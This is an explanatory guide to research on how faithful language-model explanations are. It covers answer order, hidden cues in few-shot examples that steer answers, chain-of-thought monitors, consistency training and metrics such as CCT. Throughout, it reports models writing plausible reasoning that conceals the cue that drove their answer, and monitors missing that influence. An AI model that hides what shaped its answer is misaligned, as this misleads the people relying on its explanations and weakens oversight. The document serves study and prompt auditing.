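In the original synthetic examples, the explanation read "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle". Ye and Durrett also tried reversing the clauses, to "Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student", which they thought might make the reasoning easier to follow. When the explanation came before the answer, the reversal lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy from 86.9% to 75.3% and InstructGPT's from 58.5% to 50.6%. When the answer came first, neither model's accuracy changed by more than a percentage point.

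The reversed explanation begins with the answer, "Mary". A model that imitates it has to choose a person before writing anything about who is a student, so it effectively predicts before it explains, even though the prompt is nominally explain-then-predict. The consistency figures support this interpretation. With reversed explanations placed first, InstructGPT's consistency rose from 64.8% to 97.6%, about the level it had reached with the answer first. This is a reason to check where the answer first appears in each example, including inside the explanation.

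### Catching wrong answers

A false explanation can be a useful sign that the answer is wrong. Every synthetic question has exactly one right answer, so an explanation that is consistent with a wrong answer must contain something false. When InstructGPT gave the answer first, its explanations were nearly always consistent with that answer, so almost every wrong answer came with a false statement that a program could find.

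Ye and Durrett used this to correct the model. They went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers in order and chose the first one with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

Ordinary text rarely allows such exact checks, so for e-SNLI they used a rough score $v$, the share of words in the explanation that also occur in the first sentence of the pair. They combined it with the model's probabilities for the three labels, $p$, to get adjusted probabilities:

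$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W[p; v] + b)$$

The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers learned the weights $W$ and $b$ from labelled examples, which is called calibration. With 128 labelled examples, of which only the 32 in the prompt had explanations, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 68.5%. Calibration without the explanation score reached 65.4%, so the explanations accounted for about a third of the improvement. With only 32 labelled examples, including the explanation score in calibration did not improve accuracy.

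On HotpotQA, Ye and Durrett wanted to identify the answers most likely to be right so that the model could decline the other questions. They scored each sentence of an explanation by its word overlap with the paragraph it matched best, then used the lowest score, since one false sentence can make an explanation wrong. This improved the selection, but word overlap is a crude measure. For example, "Nicholas is a governor" shares three of its four words with "Nicholas is a musician".

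### Why these checks don't measure faithfulness

The factuality check compares the explanation with the input, and the consistency check compares it with the answer. Neither tests whether the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. A model could pick "Matthew" because of where the name appears in the input, then write an explanation about Richard the governor that passes both checks.

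A faithful explanation can also be factually wrong. If the model chose "Tiffany" because it mistook Nicholas for a governor, its explanation accurately reported that mistake. But the model could have produced the same output by choosing Tiffany for some other reason and inventing the governor afterwards, in which case the explanation was unfaithful.

An inconsistent explanation is more revealing when it comes before the answer. InstructGPT once wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then named Atzerodt as the older man, so its answer didn't come from correctly comparing the two dates. But consistency is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, and Ye and Durrett liken consistency to plausibility. Calibration can work as long as false explanations occur more often with wrong answers, even if the explanations aren't faithful.

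### Answer-first prompts since 2022

Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, asked 22 models yes-or-no questions about geometric figures, with instructions but no worked examples. Fifteen models scored higher when they gave the answer before the rationale. GPT-4 did slightly better with the rationale first (74.9% against 72.9%), and two models with over 30 billion parameters scored about five points higher that way.

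Some of the advantage of putting the answer first comes from how responses were scored. Phi-3-small got 68.8% with the answer first and 53.8% with the rationale first, but about 20% of its rationale-first responses were marked wrong because they didn't end in "yes" or "no". Its accuracy on the rest was around 67%. Llama-2-7B scored 21.8% with the rationale first, far below the 50.9% it would have got by always answering "no". It also gave many unscorable responses, but those alone can't explain such a low score. Raganato and colleagues conclude that, even after allowing for unscorable responses, performance fell greatly when the rationale came first.

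*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) provides a cleaner case, on a task of choosing between statements about an image. Putting the answer before the explanation changed 39 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 500 answers, 29 from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong. The paper justifies this order on the grounds that reasoning about a wrong option can pull the model towards it.

Lin and colleagues tested a driving model that reasoned before acting. Replacing its reasoning with incorrect reasoning cut its navigation score from 72.1% to 11.8%. The reasoning clearly influenced the action, as causal faithfulness requires, but this also meant that errors in the reasoning could lead to bad actions. Models that acted first and explained afterwards did better. However, Lin and colleagues trained separate models for the two orders, so this isn't evidence that reordering a prompt would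 have the same benefit.

Asking for the answer first can lower accuracy when the model needs intermediate steps. *Short-Path Prompting in LLMs* (2025) turned grade-school math problems into multiple-choice questions and added requests such as "Answer directly, no thinking required." Accuracy then varied with the position of the correct option, which suggests guessing. In Jo's car-wash test, the model once advised walking, then gave reasoning that showed this was wrong.

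Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from reasoning in text. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes. The question length at which models succeed half the time has doubled about every year since 2019, so written reasoning is optional for a growing range of questions.

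### Answers that are settled before the reasoning

If a model can answer without reasoning in text, an explanation written before the answer may still be a justification after the fact. Researchers can investigate this with the early-answering test, which cuts off the reasoning at successive points and makes the model answer immediately. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations.

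Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used both probes and forced answers on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They also had another model read the reasoning so far and judge whether it had indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, probes and forced answers matched the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before the model reading the text could find an answer in it. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually, at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning seems to have helped the models reach their answers much more on the hard questions than on the easy ones.

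Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, report that Qwen3-4B changed its forced answer on only 32% of questions, averaged over their datasets. The rate varied widely by task. The answer never changed on 97.7% of questions about which tool to use, 58.6% of multiple-choice questions and 19.4% of problems with numerical answers, so the title's claim doesn't hold for most of the numerical problems. A stable answer also doesn't prove that the later reasoning was useless, since a check that confirms an answer could have overturned it.

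In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the study closest to few-shot prompting, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models prompts with four worked examples that contained reasoning. They used a probe to predict each model's answer just before the model began its own reasoning. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a question that the model would answer "yes" above one that it would answer "no", where 0.5 is chance. Scores were at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning also tended to help most on deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

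Reasoning can change an answer even when a probe can predict that answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning about anachronisms with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers, although the probe had predicted the original ones almost perfectly. The models therefore followed the misleading reasoning even though they hadn't needed reasoning to reach their original answers.

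Cox and colleagues also altered the activations to push models towards the wrong answer. The models then often made false claims to support that answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, or stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. These errors closely resemble Ye and Durrett's nonfactual and inconsistent explanations.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, got similar results with reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a tool. Qwen3-4B normally declined when asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available. When the researchers pushed it towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Both teams' experiments show that a model's reasoning can change to fit an answer. But because both teams kept pushing while the model wrote, the experiments don't show that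 its state before reasoning would have determined the answer on its own.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether a probe detects the model's decision or just the next option it is about to mention. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong option in a synthetic reasoning task, a probe identified that option 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the result was reversed, and the final answer was much easier to decode. Several things differed between the experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Han and colleagues conclude that decoding an answer alone doesn't establish when the model decided on it.

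Diffusion language models can fill in the parts of a text out of sequence, so an answer at the bottom may become final before the reasoning above it. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) studies this by recording when each part becomes final and by holding back the answer until a set step.

### Choosing an order

Putting the explanation first is the better default for tasks that need intermediate steps, provided the examples don't state the answer before the step that determines it. For quick judgements, both orders are worth testing on the same questions, with a scoring method that finds the answer wherever it appears. If accuracy is about equal, putting the answer first has the advantage of making it obvious that the explanation didn't produce the answer.

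With a reasoning model, the order matters less, because an explanation that precedes the answer in the reply may still come after the decision.

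## Checking the examples for patterns that steer the answer without being mentioned

Worked examples can push a model towards an answer through features their author never meant to matter, such as the position of the correct option. The model may then write a sensible explanation that doesn't mention the feature. Reading the explanation won't reveal the problem, so a prompt writer has to look for it in the examples and in how the answers change when the examples are altered.

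### When the correct answer is always (A)

The best-known demonstration is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). The researchers reordered the options in the prompts' multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always (A). They then asked new questions, including some whose correct answer was not (A), and compared the results with those from prompts without the pattern.

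Here is an invented prompt of this kind:

```
Question: Which of these floats in fresh water?
(A) a cork  (B) a brick  (C) a steel nail
Explanation: Cork is less dense than water, so it floats.
Answer: (A)

Question: Which of these months has 30 days?
(A) June  (B) July  (C) August
Explanation: July and August have 31 days, and June has 30.
Answer: (A)

Question: Which cup keeps a cold drink cold for longest?
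(A) a metal cup  (B) a foam cup  (C) a glass cup
Explanation:
```

If the position of the correct option varied across the examples, a model might explain that foam conducts heat poorly and answer (B). With the examples above, it might explain that metal holds the cold well, as anyone can feel by touching it, and answer (A). The second explanation is wrong but sounds like physics, and it doesn't mention the earlier answers.

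Turpin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The models often picked the option that the position pattern favoured and wrote chains of thought defending it. Barez and colleagues and *Lie to Me* (2026) both report that these explanations never mentioned what had influenced the answer. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. That was the largest drop for any cue in the study, including a user suggesting an answer, so the position pattern lowered accuracy by at most that much.

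Comparing the two prompts is the same kind of test as changing the brand name in the Velmar review. If a model's answer moves from foam to metal when only the positions in the examples change, an explanation that discusses only foam and metal leaves out what changed the answer. But a model that passes the test may still depend on another feature that nobody varied.

### One question argued both ways

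*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) gives an example from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was asked about the effects of an oil spill. With a neutral prompt, the model's explanation was that oil spills typically make fewer nutrients available, which supported option (A). With a cue pointing to (B), its explanation was that oil can break down and make more nutrients available to plants. Someone who saw only one of these responses would need to know some ecology to object to it.

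The cue can also be a mistake in the examples. In another case, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to choose what was most likely to produce stronger economic growth. The right answer was investment tax credits, but an example in the prompt gave a falling stock of capital goods as the answer. The model justified the wrong answer on the grounds that a falling stock can mean businesses are investing in newer, more efficient technology. In a second response, it wrote that a falling stock was unlikely to produce growth and that tax credits could, but still chose the falling stock.

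The second response is obviously broken, but coherent responses like the first were common. The researchers rated 363 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, with various cues added to the prompts. In 27.2% of them, the model followed the cue and gave internally consistent reasoning for its answer.

### Why plausibility can rise while faithfulness falls

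Each example in the invented prompt shows the model what an explanation should look like, in this case a short statement of relevant facts, and also adds to the evidence that the answer is (A). The model can learn both at once. None of the example explanations mentions the position of an option, so a model that imitates them well will also leave position out.

In a prompt where every example's answer is (A), improving the explanations would make the model's output more convincing without weakening the pattern, and adding more examples would strengthen the pattern. A faithful explanation of the metal cup answer would be that the answer has been (A) every time, but human raters would surely prefer the explanation that metal holds the cold.

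The pattern can influence which facts the model writes in its explanation, and those facts can then lead it to answer (A). In that case the explanation has causal faithfulness because it helps produce the answer, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness because it doesn't mention the pattern that influenced it.

### Prompts without examples

Removing the examples removes the position pattern, but a user's remark such as "I think the answer is (C)" can still mislead a model in a zero-shot prompt. Turpin and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples could make models more susceptible to a misleading cue than asking for the answer alone. As Chua and colleagues describe the result, the reasoning sometimes led a model to the cued answer when it would have given an unbiased answer directly.

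### Marks beside the correct answers

Later studies used stronger cues than position. Chua and colleagues placed a black square beside the correct option in every example, then beside a wrong option in the new question. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the marked wrong option 64.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% without a cue. The researchers read 55 of the responses that followed the squares, and none mentioned them.

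These examples contained answers but no explanations, so GPT-3.5 Turbo can't have learned from them to leave the squares out. It already had that habit from training. Explanations in the examples may reinforce the habit, but removing those explanations won't eliminate it.

In a subtler version, the pattern was in the content of the examples. The model had to judge whether a bet had been worth taking, given the odds and the outcome. A good bet can lose, so the outcome shouldn't matter. But in all the examples, the good bets had won and the bad ones had lost. When the new question broke this pattern, the model gave the wrong answer 47.6% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples didn't contain the pattern. None of the 15 responses the researchers reviewed mentioned inferring a rule about outcomes.

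Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, repeated such tests on three reasoning models and seven other models. They first found MMLU questions on which adding a cue switched the model's answer to the cued option. GPT-4o then judged whether the chain of thought described the cue's influence. Only repeating the cue, or mentioning it and dismissing it, didn't count. The table shows how often the models described the cue's influence after switching.

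| Cue in the examples | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | QwQ-32B-Preview | Highest of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square by the correct options | 25.2% | 35.0% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| White square by the correct options | 22.2% | 31.7% | 14.2% | 3.1% |
| The same question with a wrong answer | 25.4% | 48.8% | 13.6% | 1.7% |

The reasoning models mentioned the cue far more often than the others did, but still left it out more than half the time. In one case where the cue was mentioned, Gemini wrote that its calculation supported (A), but that it needed to select the option with the black square. The reasoning is poor, but because the explanation discloses it, a reader would know at once not to trust the answer.

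The models mentioned a cue more often when it was stated in words. When the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured an option, the three reasoning models described the influence of that opinion in 47% to 68% of the cases where they switched answers. A professor's opinion is at least a reason that a person might give, and Chua and Evans speculate that training makes some influences more acceptable to mention than others.

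Some of the switches may have been due to chance. The cues in the table changed 8% to 22% of the reasoning models' answers, while adding the neutral sentence "Please answer this question:" changed 1% to 4%, so chance can't explain most of the missing mentions. Including white squares also helped rule out the possibility that the models had seen the black-square test in their training data and learned how to respond to it.

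The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate pairs of responses in which a reasoning model gave the same answer to the same question, but only one response described the cue. GPT-4o usually preferred the response that didn't mention it. Training a model to earn such ratings may therefore teach it to hide what influenced its answers. However, the samples were small, and GPT-4o was a stand-in for the reward models that developers use.

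*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) also tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they use. Barez and colleagues give the overall rates as about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the results as under 20%. Neither summary separates cues placed in examples from other hints, so the figures in the table above are more relevant to writing few-shot prompts.

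### Position patterns in newer models

The simple always-(A) pattern already seemed to be losing its effect by 2024. Chua and colleagues dropped it from their main tests because it didn't influence GPT-3.5 Turbo enough to measure.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tried a similar pattern on ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put three examples without explanations before each of 100 medical exam questions from MedQA. In the neutral prompt, the answers to the examples were A, D and E. In the biased prompt, the researchers reordered the options so that all three answers were B. When B was the wrong answer to the new question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but this isn't evidence of unfaithfulness, because the pattern hardly influenced the models' answers.

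When a hint in a zero-shot prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, the same models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of its responses, and the other two models almost never did. Resistance to a position pattern is therefore weak evidence of resistance to other cues. The results don't cleanly compare few-shot and zero-shot prompts, because the hint named an answer and the examples only implied one.

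Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, found that patterns in the position of the correct answer can still influence reasoning models. They used 100 five-option questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and gave each model 8 or 16 worked examples. Each example had a model-written explanation of about 150 to 250 words that discussed the question without naming an option's letter. Two versions of the prompt used the same explanations, but one placed the correct answers in random positions and the other placed them all in the same position.

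The pattern changed between 10% and 34% of answers, depending on the model and on how the researchers presented the examples. The researchers then gave the chains of thought to a monitor based on GPT-5 and told it about the pattern and which position to look for. For six of the seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, the monitor found signs of the pattern's influence in only 5% of the changed answers on average. For Grok 3 Mini, it found them in 75%.

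These results are compatible with the medical ones. The models answered roughly nine out of ten medical questions correctly, so a weak cue had little chance of changing their answers. On Humanity's Last Exam they scored between 7% and 31%, and a model is more likely to rely on other cues in the prompt when it can't work out the answer. Duzan and Stickland also used more examples and included explanations in them. Nobody has varied these factors separately.

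Two details make the 5% figure less certain. Models that are unsure may change some answers by chance, leaving no influence to mention. For the Claude models, the monitor also had access only to summaries of the reasoning, which may have omitted mentions of the influence. Still, of the designs in this section, this one comes closest to isolating the problem, because moving the correct options changed answers while every example explanation stayed the same.

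### Training models to ignore the patterns

Developers can also train a model to be less sensitive to such cues. Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training, in which a model first writes its reasoning for a question without a cue. The researchers then add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option and train the model to give its original response to the altered prompt. They don't need to know the correct answers, because they only want the model to respond as it would have without the cue.

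They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on one kind of cue, a user suggesting an answer, and tested it on eight others. As a control, they trained the same model on its own responses to ordinary prompts. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each version chose the cued wrong answer than the original model did without a cue.

| Cue | Before training | Control | After consistency training |
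|---|---|---|---|
| Squares by the correct options | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| The same question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Outcomes of bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The training also helped with cues in worked examples, although it had only taught the model to ignore a user's suggestion. It worked less well on the bets, perhaps because the cue there was part of the content rather than an obvious addition. On MMLU questions, the share of responses with coherent reasoning for the cued answer fell from 27.2% to 15.1%.

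Training didn't make the model more likely to mention the cues. The researchers reviewed 30 of its responses that still followed the squares, and again none mentioned them. Its explanations became more faithful only in the sense that the squares influenced its answers less, so there was less influence to leave out.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found that consistency training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues. But *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work showing that the method can worsen misalignment a model already has. And according to *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), the model learns to follow cues less without learning which ones it should follow.

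That last problem matters for few-shot prompting, which works by giving the model patterns to follow. DeepSeek-R1 used such a pattern as intended when it learned the boundaries between rating levels from 30 labelled reviews. Chua and colleagues saw a hint of the downside after training, when their model's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks where it was supposed to repeat a user's mistakes.

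### Whether a model can report the pattern

It may seem unfair to expect a model to mention a pattern it can't detect in its own processing. People also respond to influences they can't name. The previous answers could shift a model towards (A) even if the model doesn't represent their influence in a form it can put into words.

This is a good reason not to call the explanation a lie, but the explanation is still unfaithful, and it misleads anyone who uses it to find out why the model chose metal.

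Models also seem able to report some of these influences. Gemini described following the squares in about a third of the switches they caused, and Grok 3 Mini often mentioned the position pattern. Models and responses that don't mention a cue may therefore have noticed it too. But when Chua and Evans told the non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning, the models didn't mention the cues significantly more often.

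Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether models could recognise a cue separately from whether they reported using it. The cues were signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, either stated in a summary or left for the model to infer from material such as emails. All 15 models were less likely to say that they were tailoring their answer when they had to infer the preference. Yet when the researchers showed the material to 11 of the models and asked which way it leaned, each was right more than 80% of the time, so they could evidently read the cues. But recognising that someone's emails lean conservative is easier than recognising that they have changed one's own answer, so the models may still have left some influences unmentioned because they did not notice them.

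*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is reasonable when the hint only adds support to an answer the model had other grounds for. It is less convincing when moving the correct options in the examples is enough to reverse the answer, because the explanation then omits what determined the answer.

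### Checking a prompt

The first step is to balance the positions of the correct answers. With eight examples and four options, each position should hold the correct answer twice. The order should be irregular, since A, B, C, D, A, B, C, D is itself a pattern. Three examples can't cover five positions, so a short prompt needs arrangements that vary between runs. If an explanation refers to an option by its letter, the letter has to change when the option moves. Referring to the option's content, as Duzan and Stickland did, is easier.

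The same check applies to anything else that separates correct options from wrong ones. The correct option might always be the longest, or the only one with a full stop. In yes-or-no tasks, every "yes" example might mention a number. The bet examples show that shuffling options won't remove a pattern in the content. Removing one takes at least a few examples that break the pattern, such as a good bet that lost.

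Asking the model to reason before answering is no substitute for checking the examples. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters favoured an option because of its position. When the models explained their reasoning first, this preference grew much stronger in three of them and reversed direction in the fourth.

The second step is to test whether position still matters. The prompt writer can run a set of questions with known answers twice, once with balanced examples and once with examples whose correct option is always in the same place. A further run can shuffle the options in the test questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) did this for a law-school admission test, using the same shuffled order for every model so that the results were comparable. Answers given before and after shuffling have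 to be compared by the content of the chosen option, because the same letter may now stand for a different one.

Total accuracy can hide changes in both directions, so it is better to compare answers question by question and count how many moved towards the favoured position. Repeating one run unchanged, or with a harmless extra sentence, shows how many answers change anyway.

To compare accuracy, the LSAT study used McNemar's exact test, which considers only the questions that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other. If the order made no difference, about half of these answers should change in each direction. Suppose 20 answers went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about four times in a thousand, so the order almost certainly mattered.

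If many answers change with the order, the explanations for those questions are worth rechecking. When the explanation supports metal in one ordering and foam in another, neither version can be the whole reason for its answer, however good it sounds.

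## Measuring whether the explanations are faithful

Moving the correct options in a prompt's examples tests for one influence that the prompt writer already suspects. Researchers have also developed general tests that score the faithfulness of a model's explanations. The difficulty for all of them, described in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), is that nobody usually knows what process led to the answer. The tests therefore change something and draw conclusions from whether the answer changes.

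Researchers can test causal faithfulness by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. To test explanatory faithfulness, they can change parts of the question to find which ones affect the answer, then compare those with the parts the explanation mentions.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model from Anthropic on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They prompted it with "Let's think step by step" and no worked examples, and collected 100 chains of thought per question, which averaged four sentences each.

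For the early-answering test, they cut each chain after every sentence in turn, starting with no reasoning, and made the model answer from what was left. They plotted how often the model gave the same answer as with the full chain against the fraction of the chain kept. The area over this curve measures how much the answers depended on the reasoning, and an area of 0 means cutting the chain never changed the answer. Suppose four-sentence chains lead to the same answer 40% of the time with no sentences, 50% with one, 60% with two, 90% with three and 100% with all four. If straight lines join these points, the area over the curve is 0.325.

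In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the chain to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The first model had correctly calculated that this was 7.2% of the population. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

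The table gives the area over the curve for both tests on four of the benchmarks, along with the model's accuracy.

| Benchmark | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

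On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. An increase in accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for these tests.

A low score means that the model could usually reach its answer without the text, but the text may still describe the reasons for the answer accurately. The mistake test can also underestimate how much the model relies on the text. If the model corrects the mistake in a later sentence, its answer stays the same even though it used the text.

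A high score has limits too. The program that Levy and colleagues imagined, with its misleading numbers, would do well on both tests.

Lanham and colleagues checked two ways the chain of thought could help the model without a reader noticing. Replacing the chain with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the model wasn't benefiting just from having more tokens to process. Paraphrasing the chain left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the model hadn't hidden useful information in its choice of words. Both results are for one model from 2023.

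The same tests work with a few-shot prompt if the worked examples stay fixed and only the model's chain of thought for the new question changes. They don't work when the answer comes before the explanation.

### Inserting a word into the question

The counterfactual test works whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into a question and looked for cases where the model's answer changed. If the new explanation didn't mention any of the inserted words, they counted it as unfaithful.

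One e-SNLI item describes a man in a black suit, and its second sentence is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model changed its answer to "contradiction" and its explanation to "A man is not a tall person." The new explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out "blue", and it is also false.

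Atanasova and colleagues tested small T5 models they had trained on human explanations. They inserted words into the questions, either using a network trained to find words that change the answer or picking adjectives and adverbs at random. Using both methods, they found an unfaithful explanation for up to 37% of e-SNLI questions, 52% of ComVE questions and 59% of CoS-E questions.

These percentages depend on how many insertions the researchers tried. They tested four candidates at each of four positions with each method, and testing more would probably have exposed more failures. Atanasova and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as overall rates of unfaithfulness. They also acknowledge that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the question.

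Another test turned the explanation into a new question. In one case, the model had answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new sentence pair, it answered "entailment", so the reasons in its explanation weren't enough to produce its original answer. This test found unfaithful explanations for up to 40% of ComVE questions but fewer than 10% of e-SNLI questions. ComVE had also looked worse on the word-insertion test, but by a smaller margin.

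*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* argues that such tests only measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, because they don't examine its inner workings. Siegel and colleagues (2024) reply that if changing a word changes the answer, this reveals something about how the model reached it. They add that examining a model's inner workings doesn't guarantee a better test, since one method meant to detect what a model "knows" from its activations often picked up unrelated features.

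### Why repeating the question passes the test

A model can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because the explanation will then always include the inserted word. A useful explanation has to leave out what didn't affect the answer, so that readers can see which words mattered.

Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed the correlational counterfactual test (CCT). It uses every insertion, including those that leave the answer unchanged, and checks whether explanations mention words more often when they had more effect. To measure the effect, it compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer before the insertion ($P$) and after it ($Q$):

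$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

This is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1. The CCT score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A score of 0 means mentions are uncorrelated with influence, and a positive score means explanations mention influential words more often than other words.

In one example, Llama-2-70B had to judge whether four horses pulling a carriage were scrawny. It gave "neutral" a probability of 75.0% and "contradiction" 23.6%. After the researchers changed "horses" to "joyous horses", the probabilities were 4.9% and 94.4%, a distance of 0.70 between the two predictions. The new explanation said that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. The logic is poor, but the explanation does mention the word that changed the answer.

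Using probabilities also avoids an arbitrary cutoff. A word that raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% may change the model's choice between two options, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't, even though its effect is much larger.

Siegel and colleagues gave three Llama-2 base models 20 worked examples with human explanations, in both orders. These are the results for the largest model:

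| Measure and order | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-changing words left out, answer first | 29.3% | 24.1% | 70.0% |
| Answer-changing words left out, explanation first | 37.2% | 28.8% | 69.2% |
| CCT score, answer first | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |
| CCT score, explanation first | 0.304 | 0.038 | 0.238 |

ECQA does best on the original test and worst on the CCT. Its explanations usually mention the inserted word whether or not it affected the answer, perhaps because they are long and repeat much of the question. The human explanations in the prompt are also long and repetitive, since they argue against the wrong options as well as for the right one. Someone who used only the original test could conclude that ECQA examples make a model more faithful, when they may mostly make it repeat more of the question.

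At all three model sizes, putting the answer before the explanation gave higher CCT scores on e-SNLI, but the reverse order gave higher scores on ComVE.

### How length changes the score

The CCT needs answer probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their models. In 2025, Siegel and colleagues introduced a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which only records whether the answer changed. Across their experiments, it accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT scores, compared with 9% for the original counterfactual test.

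Let $T$ be the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention, and $F$ the share of the other insertions that they mention. Let $k$ be the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of others. Then:

$$\text{phi-CCT}=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(T-F)}{\sqrt{(kT+F)\,\big(k(1-T)+(1-F)\big)}}$$

Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 insertions and 50 of them change the answer, so $k$ is 50/950, or about 0.053. The model explains its answers under two prompts, one asking for concise explanations and one for comprehensive ones. For simplicity, the same insertions change the answer under both prompts.

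| | Concise | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions among the 50 that changed the answer | 20 ($T$ = 0.4) | 45 ($T$ = 0.9) |
| Mentions among the other 950 | 95 ($F$ = 0.1) | 570 ($F$ = 0.6) |
| $T-F$ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual test (share mentioned) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| phi-CCT | 0.205 | 0.134 |

For the concise explanations, the calculation is:

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.0526}\times 0.3}{\sqrt{0.1211\times 0.9316}}\approx 0.205$$

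The comprehensive explanations score much better on the counterfactual test, while the concise ones score better on the phi-CCT, even though the gap between the two mention rates is 0.3 for both kinds of explanation. A prompt that changes only the length of explanations can therefore change either score, and can move the two in opposite directions.

The phi-CCT falls because answer-changing insertions are rare. The comprehensive explanations mention 25 more of them, but also 475 more of the insertions that left the answer unchanged. If half of the 1,000 insertions had changed the answer, the same mention rates would have given both kinds of explanation a score of 0.346.

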